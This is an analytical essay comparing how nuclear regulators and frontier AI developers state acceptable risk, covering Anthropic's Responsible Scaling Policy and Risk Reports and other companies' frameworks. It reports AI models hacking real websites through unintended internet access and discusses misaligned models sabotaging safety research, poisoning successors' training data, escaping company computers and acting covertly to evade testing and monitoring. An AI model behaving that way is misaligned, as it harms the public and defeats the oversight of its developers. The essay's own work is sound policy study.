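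Since then Japanese utilities have built sea walls and added backup power supplies. They now estimate that particular natural hazards, such as earthquakes and tsunamis, would cause core damage between once in 10 million and once in 10 billion reactor-years. Ten billion years is more than twice the age of the Earth. The new defences may well have cut the risk a great deal, but no record of earthquakes or tsunamis is long enough to check estimates this low.

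The accident also showed how little the health objectives cover. Nobody died promptly from radiation, so there was no harm as measured by prompt deaths, although more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Japan's interim goal is for releases of more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, the isotope responsible for most long-term contamination, to happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Fukushima released roughly 100 times that amount of caesium-137.

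### Downer's argument and the engineers' reply

The sociologist John Downer argues in *Disowning Fukushima* (2014) that experts protect the credibility of risk estimates by explaining away each accident. Sometimes they say the estimate did not fail, because the plant was never meant to survive such a large tsunami. They may accept that it failed but say this has no bearing on other plants, which have different designs or stricter regulators. They may blame people for breaking the rules on which the estimate depended. Or they may concede that the method was flawed but say they have since corrected it.

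Any of these explanations can be true, but Downer objects that one of them is available after almost any accident, so no accident ever counts against the estimates in general. In *Rational Accidents* (2023) he contrasts reactors with airliners. Airlines fly large numbers of similar aircraft for millions of hours a year, and manufacturers change the designs slowly, so experience can show how reliable the aircraft are. Reactors are too few and too varied for experience to show how reliable they are.

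Engineers reply that the differences between plants are physical facts, not excuses. A reactor with a strong containment building is less likely to contaminate a region than one without. They also argue that if an analysis leaves out tsunamis, they should be added, and that a PRA helps find a plant's weak points even if its overall risk estimate is wrong, much as Lewis's group argued in 1978.

Regulators do not rely on the total alone either. In comments on the NRC's new rule for advanced reactors, one person quoted a National Academy of Engineering report that there would always be accident scenarios nobody had expected. The NRC (2026) agreed. The rule requires defence in depth partly for this reason, and does not let an applicant rely solely on a single piece of equipment or human action to deal with the full range of accidents.

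This is a good defence of PRA as a way to find and compare weaknesses. It is less convincing as a defence of a figure like one in a million, because the engineers' case depends on corrections that would take thousands more reactor-years to test. The industry could also answer Downer's critique more easily if it stated in advance what kind of accident, at what kind of plant, would show that its estimates were too low.

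### What other countries require

*Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) summarises an international survey of nuclear regulators, with answers as of 2024. The table gives some of the criteria for core damage per reactor-year.

| Country | Existing plants | New plants |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Limit: 1 in a million | Limit: 1 in a million |
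| Finland | Goal: 1 in 100,000 | Limit: 1 in 100,000 |
| Hungary | Limit: 1 in 10,000 | Limit: 1 in 100,000 |
| Switzerland | Limit: 1 in 10,000; goal: 1 in 100,000 | None listed |
| China, South Korea | Goal: 1 in 10,000 | Goal: 1 in 100,000 |
| Japan, United States | Goal: 1 in 10,000 | Same |
| Sweden | Operators set their own goals | None listed |
| Belgium, Germany, Spain | None | None |

The US figure is at the lenient end, especially for new plants. Switzerland has put its limit of 1 in 10,000 into law. Sweden's regulator sets no number but makes each operator choose and justify one. The operators' choices range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000.

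British regulators base their targets on the public's risk of death rather than on the risk of core damage. The upper level is 1 in 10,000 per year and the lower is 1 in a million. Both apply to the whole site, so building a second reactor next to the first uses up part of the allowance. For an accident that kills 100 people, the upper level is 1 in 100,000 per year and the lower is 1 in 10 million. Gordon and colleagues describe these levels as targets that help the regulator make decisions, not as legal limits. Below the lower level, the regulator will generally not spend time seeking improvements, but the operator still has a legal duty to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

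The Netherlands has a stricter rule for large accidents. The chance of an accident that kills *n* people, where *n* is more than 10, may not exceed

1/1,000 ÷ *n*² per year

The Dutch limit is 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. An accident ten times as deadly must be 100 times rarer, compared with 32 times on Farmer's line. The limit for 100 deaths matches the level at which British regulators generally stop asking for further safety improvements, although the Dutch count only deaths from high doses and not later cancers. The Netherlands also forbids a plant's core damage frequency from rising above 1 in 10,000 at any moment, so an owner cannot offset a dangerous fortnight of maintenance with lower risk at other times.

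Most countries still state their criteria for each reactor separately. The Fukushima accident prompted regulators to consider goals for whole sites, including the pools that store spent fuel, but few have adopted any.

### Japan's debate about formal goals

Japan has had interim numerical goals since 2003 but has never formally adopted a national policy on them. A committee organised by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency and the University of Tokyo was still discussing one in May 2026.

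Zheng and colleagues, who drew on the committee's discussions but speak only for themselves, think the obvious goal, a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000, would do harm. Japanese utilities already report frequencies 10 to 100 times lower, so every plant would pass at once, and operators might conclude that they had done enough. But a goal of 1 in a million would tempt utilities to adjust their assumptions until their results met it, perhaps without realising it. Japan's regulator could not easily detect this, because it comments on the utilities' analyses without verifying them rigorously.

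Under the proposed solution, the regulator would set upper limits on the public's risk of death and on large releases of caesium. Each utility would then set its own target for core damage, below its latest estimate. A utility whose plant has an estimate of 5 in 100,000 might aim for 1 in 100,000, and would have to recalculate the estimate and set a new target every ten years.

A utility could still cheat by starting with a pessimistic risk estimate and then lowering it on paper. To guard against this, the proposal requires physical changes to the plant and a rigorous review by the regulator. That review would need many more risk analysts than Japan has now.

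### The NRC's rule for new reactors

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that could apply to any type of reactor. The staff's drafts of the new rule, known as Part 53, would have made the 1986 health objectives a binding requirement for the first time. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) describes how this requirement stayed in the drafts up to the one the staff sent the commissioners in March 2023. The commissioners then rejected the requirement. White works for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an advocacy group that had lobbied against the requirement, arguing that it would force every applicant to produce a detailed PRA.

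The final rule is optional for applicants and took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. It contains no figure for acceptable risk. The eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires applicants to choose measures of the plant's overall risk and show that the plant meets targets that are "acceptable to" the NRC and "provide an appropriate level of safety".

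The NRC says that an applicant may still use the old numerical health objectives or propose something else. One reason for this flexibility is that the fuel in some molten salt reactors is already liquid, so "core damage" has no clear meaning.

Critics objected to the rule for opposite reasons. One commenter wanted an "actual number set" of acceptable risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists thought the vague wording would make it harder to ensure that new reactors were as safe as existing ones. Hybrid Power Technologies, a reactor company, called the requirement a "back-door" attempt to bring back the health objectives. Another commenter predicted that applicants would use those objectives anyway, because the NRC had historically taken years to approve a new measure of risk.

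The NRC changed little in response. It repeated that "no single regulatory requirement governs" whether a plant is safe enough. It had treated the safety goals the same way since 1986. In August 2026 it published draft guidance on acceptable measures and targets, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, with comments due by 21 September. Under Part 53, as in Sweden, the company therefore proposes the number, but the NRC must approve it before granting a licence.

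### Changes since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations (Executive Order 14300). Among other changes, the NRC was to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" so that safety assessments would focus on "credible, realistic risks". The agency responded with a 553-page proposal, reported in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2 July 2026).

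The proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would sort accidents partly by how often the initiating event happens. The most frequent would get the full conservative analysis, rarer ones would get a lighter one, and some that the NRC now considers could be excluded as not credible. The cut-off frequencies are in separate draft guidance. The NRC chose initiating events over whole accident sequences because an applicant can estimate their frequency without a full PRA. There may be plenty of data on pipe breaks or losses of grid power, but TEPCO got the frequency of a large tsunami wrong, and a cut-off based on a bad estimate would remove the hazard from the analysis.

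Another part of the proposal would let core damage frequency help determine whether the NRC reviews a change to an existing plant. Owners can already make minor changes without asking the NRC, but when the agency revised the criteria for such changes in 1999, it did not let owners use a PRA to show that a change is minor. The proposal would let them do so if the calculated increases in core damage and large early releases were small enough, the NRC had already accepted their risk model for another purpose, and the plant kept its defence in depth and safety margins.

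The proposal would also relax the policy of keeping reactors away from crowded areas. The NRC relied on that policy when Bernthal objected that the agency's health objectives would allow a plant in Central Park. The agency would still prefer sparsely populated sites but would accept others if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified them. It has not yet written the guidance for those assessments.

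None of this was final by late October 2026. The first major reactor rule the NRC completed under the order was a separate one that lets applicants reuse test data from government reactor programmes (gHale, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, 2026). In November the agency announced that it would also narrow the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had proposed the first set of numerical goals in 1980. The committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

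## Anthropic's policy: from acceptable levels to a weighing of risks and benefits

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Up to version 2.2 (May 2025), Anthropic promised to keep catastrophic risks "below acceptable levels". Since version 3.0 (February 2026), it has instead promised to publish its assessment of the risks and explain whether the benefits justify them. Neither promise includes a number for how much risk is acceptable.

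### Capability thresholds and matching safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used capability thresholds instead of a numerical risk target. It paired each threshold with safeguards "intended to mitigate risk to acceptable levels", graded by AI Safety Level (ASL). All of Anthropic's models had to meet ASL-2, and more dangerous ones would have to meet ASL-3 or ASL-4.

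| If a model could... | Anthropic would need... |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 protection against misuse and theft |
| Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme | ASL-4 protection, which the company had not yet defined |
| Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 protection against theft, and a written case that risks from misaligned goals were acceptable |
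| Dramatically speed up the scaling of AI | At least ASL-4 protection against theft, and probably a written case |

Anthropic tested its models regularly to see whether they were near a threshold. A full assessment was due when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or after six months of improvements to an existing model. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. The company could rule out the two research thresholds by showing that the model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

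These figures determined when to test and how hard the tests were, but not how much risk could remain once the safeguards were in place. Suppose ASL-3 safeguards stop 99 out of 100 serious attempts to get help with a weapon. If there are ten attempts a year, one would succeed every ten years on average. If there are 1,000, ten would succeed every year. The risk would be 100 times higher, even though the safeguards were equally strong.

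Anthropic wrote that it weighed the risks and benefits of AI development when it chose these standards. It must therefore have had some view of how much risk was tolerable, but the policy, like the old reactor rules, listed only the resulting safeguards.

The promise also had an exception, which Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. A footnote let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. The first version had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency". Many people nevertheless understood the policy as a firm commitment to pause if the safeguards were not ready, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

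### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

By early 2026 the thresholds were becoming hard to apply. On 10 February, according to its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher. But it said that ruling out this ability with confidence was getting harder and required judgments that were "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, and rated that risk "very low but not negligible". Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic removed both the entry-level researcher threshold and the promise of a written case that the risks were acceptable.

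In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

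Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. It now thought the evidence was too ambiguous to persuade them and that politicians were more interested in growth and competitiveness. It also doubted it could meet the highest standards alone. RAND, a research institute, had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

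Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies the change mainly by competition. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

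Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also changed its policy because the old one gave it an incentive to find that its models had not crossed a threshold, since crossing one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Zheng and colleagues had a similar worry about Japanese utilities facing a strict goal for core damage. Removing the consequences of crossing a threshold may make a developer's assessments more honest, but those consequences were also supposed to force the developer to act on the assessments.

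### Plans, recommendations and "strong arguments"

Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations describe what it would take to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low". Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

The two lists differ greatly in places. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to RAND's level 4, which is meant to stop theft by states. For its own models of this kind, it plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses and share warnings with policymakers. The company could therefore release a model with weaker protection than it believes the industry needs.

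Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" instead of adopting a fixed set of safeguards. For the simpler weapons threat, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. The NRC's first safety goal of 1986 also ruled out "significant" risk, but the NRC then defined the word with a number, and Anthropic does not. If the chance of a catastrophic attack were 1 in 1,000 per year without AI, one reader might call a 10 percent increase significant, while another might reserve the word for a doubling and so accept ten times as much added risk.

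Anthropic does give numbers for some capabilities. It will consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is probably the reason. If AI normally improves ninefold in a year by some measure, doubling the speed would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). These definitions make the threshold easier to recognise, but they do not include the probability of a catastrophe once a model has crossed it.

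Four smaller revisions followed between April and July. Version 3.1 made clear that the company could still choose to pause. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, to request an outside review of the company's risk assessments. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological weapons, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

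### Absolute risk, marginal risk and benefits

Under version 3, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must assess the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk, which is what they add to the risk from other developers' models. It must also explain whether it believes the benefits to the world justify the risks. If a decision to go ahead depends partly on the marginal risk being small, the board of directors and the Trust must both approve the report.

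The extra approval matters because marginal risk can make a large danger look small. Suppose five developers sell similar models that together create a 100 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe each year. If any one developer withdrew, most people seeking help with a weapon would switch to another model, and the chance would fall only to 99 in 100,000. Each developer could truthfully report a marginal risk of 1 in 100,000, but those five figures add up to 5 in 100,000, which leaves out 95 percent of the danger. British nuclear regulators avoid this problem by judging all the reactors on a site together. Anthropic's requirement to report absolute risk as well makes the rest of the danger visible but does not limit it.

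Comparing risks with benefits also changes the acceptance criterion. With a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 per year, a developer could not release a model with a risk of 1 in 1,000, however useful it was. A developer that weighs risks against benefits can release that model if the benefits are large enough, and doubling the benefits doubles the risk it can justify. British nuclear regulators use both methods, setting an upper level of risk and weighing costs only below it. Williams and Freund point out that under version 3, Anthropic could find a model's risk unacceptably high and still justify releasing it.

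One of the benefits Anthropic considers is its own success. Its *Risk Report* (2026) of February and the second report, published in August, each have a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company. This follows from its view that the world is safer with a careful developer among the leaders. But a company could make the same argument for almost any model that kept it competitive, so the argument does little to distinguish acceptable releases from unacceptable ones.

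### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models up to 15 July, raised the risk rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research as "low". According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was less confident in this second rating than before because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

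Anthropic also publishes a system card with each new model, describing its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, concludes that the model does not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. This comparison is a useful shortcut if the stronger model's risk was acceptable, but it does not show how large that risk was.

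The misalignment section of the August report is the most formal of its three main analyses, as the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes. It concerns models that cause harm on purpose, for example by sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of their successors or escaping from the company's computers. It does not cover honest mistakes such as careless code. Anthropic breaks the risk down as follows:

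risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The company adds up this product for three kinds of misalignment and considers deliberate tampering separately. Its main claims express the likelihoods in words.

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or how harmful | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
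| Already known | Expected harm "low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown, and present in most situations | "Very unlikely" to exist | "Somewhat likely" |
| Unknown, and present only in certain situations | Expected harm "low" | "Likely" |
| Deliberately engineered by someone | Risk "low" | No separate claim |

The evidence includes tests in which the models did poorly at reasoning without revealing it and at disguising their actions. Anthropic also cites its experience with earlier models, its assessments of the new models' behavior, and automated monitoring of their use inside the company. Taken at face value, these claims implied that the risk was very low, but Anthropic rated it "low" because it had become less certain of the claims.

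In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the document, Mowshowitz agrees that "low" is a reasonable rating but finds several of the arguments weak. He objects that if misalignment affected most situations and nobody had noticed it, safeguards would probably not prevent the harm either. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice as much as it expects. In one set of tests, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when events at its competitor OpenAI led it to review old records.

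The claims also depend on one another. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if its models were better at acting covertly than it believes. This resembles a common-cause failure in a reactor, because a model that was good at acting covertly could get past both testing and monitoring. Adding more tests of the same kind would hardly help.

### Trying to recover the accepted risk

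Readers can follow the structure of the misalignment argument, but they cannot convert its wording into a probability. Different fields use the same words for different probabilities. For example, the UN's climate panel uses "very unlikely" for anything below 10 percent, while US intelligence analysts use it for 5 to 20 percent.

Take the unknown misalignment that would be present in most situations. One reader might suppose that it has a 1 in 20 chance of existing, would cause a catastrophe one time in ten if nothing stopped it, and would get past the safeguards two times in five:

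1/20 × 1/10 × 2/5 = 1 in 500

Another might think that "very unlikely" means 1 in 1,000, that a catastrophe would follow one time in 100, and that the safeguards would fail three times in ten:

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 3/10 ≈ 1 in 330,000

The second estimate is more than 600 times lower than the first, although both fit the company's wording. The reader would also need to know whether the result applied to a year, a single model or the whole time the models were in use. The NRC avoided that ambiguity by stating its benchmarks per reactor-year.

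The change from "very low" to "low" shows that Anthropic thinks the risk has risen or that its evidence has weakened. But a reader cannot tell whether the risk doubled or increased a hundredfold, or how much further it would have to rise before Anthropic stopped.

The August report gave one unusually concrete figure on chemical and biological weapons. One of Anthropic's main safeguards against this threat is its classifiers, programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters were missing from 133 million contractor conversations over eleven months. The gap began before the February report, so the company had rated the threat without knowing about it. It later raised the rating retroactively, though not above "low".

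The risk depends on how many of the contractors meant harm, which can't be inferred from the number of unfiltered conversations. Contractors may be much less dangerous than the general public. If one conversation in a billion came from someone seriously trying to build a weapon, the chance of even one such conversation would have been about 1 in 8. If it was one in 10 million, there would have been about 13. The risk also depends on how much the model helped, how likely the person was to succeed and how many people the weapon would kill.

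The gap also shows that any risk estimate, numerical or not, can rest on a false assumption. If Anthropic had published a probability in February, it would have calculated that number on the assumption that the filters were working. TEPCO's analysts made a similar mistake at Fukushima when they expected the generators to stay dry. But a published number would have let outsiders see how much Anthropic changed its estimate after finding the fault.

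### What outside reviewers could check

Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic would be evaluating itself. Version 3 requires outside review of a Risk Report only when a model is highly capable and the company has removed a significant amount from the public version. The Trust could have requested a review of the August report but did not.

METR reviewed parts of the report anyway, at Anthropic's invitation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review of the misalignment analysis as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it made no redactions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the result as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk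 was low.

In October the company went further and began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious users or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it disagreed about whether they had reached the company's early warning threshold for automated research, finding it plausible that they had already crossed it.

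Readers could check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Much of it was open to more than one interpretation. METR's agreement supports the rating better than the company's word alone, but the public has to trust both METR's reading of the evidence and its judgment of what "low" means.

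### Today's models and a 25 percent chance of disaster

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given much more alarming figures in public. In a 2023 podcast interview with the investor Logan Bartlett, he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. At an Axios event in September 2025, he gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly". Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024, had earlier put his probability of disaster at 10 to 90 percent.

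These figures are compatible with the "low" ratings. Amodei was talking about the future of AI as a whole, including models that nobody has built and companies that Anthropic does not control. The Risk Report assesses the models Anthropic had in July 2026, including Model 2, an unreleased model that the company uses internally. It considers whether those models could corrupt their successors but does not estimate the risk from more capable models in general. Mowshowitz would have liked such an estimate, though he accepted that the report was already long.

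Suppose Amodei's 25 percent applies to the next ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 1 in 35 per year. If it doubled every year, it would start at about 1 in 3,600 and reach 13 percent in the tenth year. In the second case, someone could reasonably call the first year's risk low and still expect a 25 percent chance of disaster over the decade.

Each model helps to bring about the next. A developer could accept each year's models because their own risk was low or only slightly higher than before, yet never decide whether the risk over the whole decade was acceptable. Small changes at a nuclear plant can add up in the same way, but the NRC compares the total with a benchmark. Anthropic's Risk Reports contain no similar test for the combined risk of successive models.

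Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September, warning that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson replied that the company had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks".

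### The critics and the company's answer

Critics disagree about whether version 3 made the policy worse or only more candid. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf said she thought Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" to show that it was open for business. She also complained that Anthropic's policies had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that chatbots already do.

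Williams and Freund were also unhappy at first, because they thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a costly and therefore credible warning, while a report of high risk would attract much less attention. They also feared that other companies would weaken their promises without publishing more in return. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they eventually decided it was better for Anthropic to be honest about this than to keep a commitment it would not follow. They credited the company with keeping its existing safeguards and reporting on models it uses only internally.

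On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster. In the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

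*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre's supporting announcement criticised the February policy for dropping the company's unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic did weaken those commitments, but it published its reasons the same day. The share sale, which raised over $81 billion, gives the criticism more force, because the company that decides whether a model's benefits to the world outweigh its risks now has public shareholders who profit from its release. The statement gives no figure for acceptable risk either, and its signatories would probably not agree on one.

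Amodei had answered many of these criticisms in October, in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety. He defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility and admitted to some mistakes elsewhere. He listed decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model and strictly limiting biological questions. He called the strategy a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible development is possible and so raises standards across the industry. He argued that this works far better if the company is at the frontier.

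The costly decisions are good evidence that the company takes the risks seriously. The rest of the argument depends on how much Anthropic's presence at the frontier improves its competitors' behaviour and how much it speeds them all up. Amodei's public estimate of a 25 percent chance of disaster is consistent with that presence having lowered the chance from, for example, 30 percent, or having raised it from 20. Even a fairly dangerous model might be worth releasing in the first case, while the safest model in the industry might not be in the second.

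## How other AI developers state the risk they accept

Anthropic's main competitors are no more specific about acceptable risk. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025); OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with new laws; Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026); Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*; and xAI's framework (2026), which took effect on 30 June.

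| Framework | Harm covered | Wording in place of a numerical tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness (April 2025) | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| OpenAI, Governance (May 2026) | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident | Risks must stay "within acceptable levels" |
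| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | "Severe" harm, with lighter rules for "significant" harm | Safeguards must bring the risk to "an acceptable level" |
| Meta (April 2026) | Catastrophic outcomes, described through threat scenarios | Whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario |
| xAI (June 2026) | "Severe or systemic harm" | "Acceptable levels", with a "margin of security" |

A risk tolerance needs both a severity and a probability, and none of these phrases includes a probability. The Dutch limit on nuclear accidents has both, allowing an accident that kills 50 people no more than once in 2.5 million years and one that kills 2,000 no more than once in 4 billion years. OpenAI's two frameworks use roughly the same two levels of harm, but neither gives a frequency.

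### OpenAI

OpenAI's newer framework explains how the company complies with the law in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) published it, the company said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. In the newer framework, OpenAI says it estimates both the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it does not say how high a probability it would accept.

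The Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds for each type of risk. A model at the High threshold could significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen.

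OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a designee, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and release the model. The chief executive can also decide without the group, although the board of directors can reverse the decision. OpenAI therefore specifies who accepts the risk but leaves how much to accept to that person's judgment at the time.

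The Critical threshold first became important on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that a new model, Astra, might have reached it for cyberattacks. OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model that reached the threshold until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded to this and to a separate security incident involving the company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and stopped much of its work on Astra until it could move that work to more secure systems. Monitoring the models added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

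OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The episode is good evidence that a threshold with no probability attached can still lead a company to take expensive precautions. But OpenAI said it would start the largest run only after gathering "more evidence of alignment", and did not specify how much.

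### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind considers the risk from a model acceptable if the model is below all of the company's capability thresholds, because such a model should not be able to contribute much to serious harm. If a model crosses a misuse threshold, the company can release it once safeguards have "brought the residual risk of harm to an acceptable level". This standard is circular because it defines acceptable risk as risk that safeguards have made acceptable. The company does list factors it considers, including how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what other companies' models can do.

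Google DeepMind's rules for accepting risk assign the decision to an "appropriate governance function" without identifying it further. A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework an improvement overall but describes its new governance section as "thin" and criticizes the company's continued reliance on internal judgment.

When a developer takes other companies' models into account, the risk it accepts depends partly on its competitors. Google DeepMind reasons that if similar models are already available with few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. OpenAI has a narrower exception. It may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but it must announce the change, remain more protective than that developer, and not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk.

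Suppose one company's filters stop 90 percent of dangerous requests and a competitor's stop 60 percent. The first company could let its rate fall to 70 percent and still be more careful than its competitor, but three times as many dangerous requests would get through as before. Whether OpenAI's exception would allow this depends on what "meaningfully" means.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026) announced a "more rigorous" framework. Previously, a model reached the highest threshold if it could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The new wording is "substantially contribute", which should cover more models because a model can contribute to an attack that would also be possible without it.

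In the earlier framework, Meta also promised to "stop development" if it could not mitigate the risk from a model at that threshold. The corresponding sentence in the new version refers only to a table of measures. Both versions define the thresholds by how much a model would help with an attack, not by how likely the attack is.

### The numbers that xAI set and dropped

Until June 2026, xAI was an exception. Its August 2025 framework set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. Its dishonesty rate also had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

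xAI (2025) kept both numbers in the version dated 30 December and called them "risk acceptance criteria". It also used California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk, which includes the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

The June 2026 framework contains neither the two test limits nor the figures for deaths and damage. xAI now promises to release a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a margin of security. That margin is of little use without a stated level of acceptable risk to measure it from. The framework also does not identify who makes the decision or explain why xAI removed the numbers.

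Losing the numbers may not matter much. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had not linked them to any particular threat scenario or safeguard. The MASK limit was also lenient, since a model that lied in 49 percent of the tests would have passed.

xAI did not apply the criteria consistently either. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post about the August version, reports that the company dismissed concerns about a coding model's MASK results because it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant. The criterion made no exception for coding models. The post adds that xAI did not say whether it had met the 1-in-20 limit.

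### From a test score to a probability of harm

xAI's criterion covered only how often a model answers restricted questions, which is like the failure probability of one safety system in a reactor. A probabilistic risk assessment also covers how often accidents start and how much harm they do.

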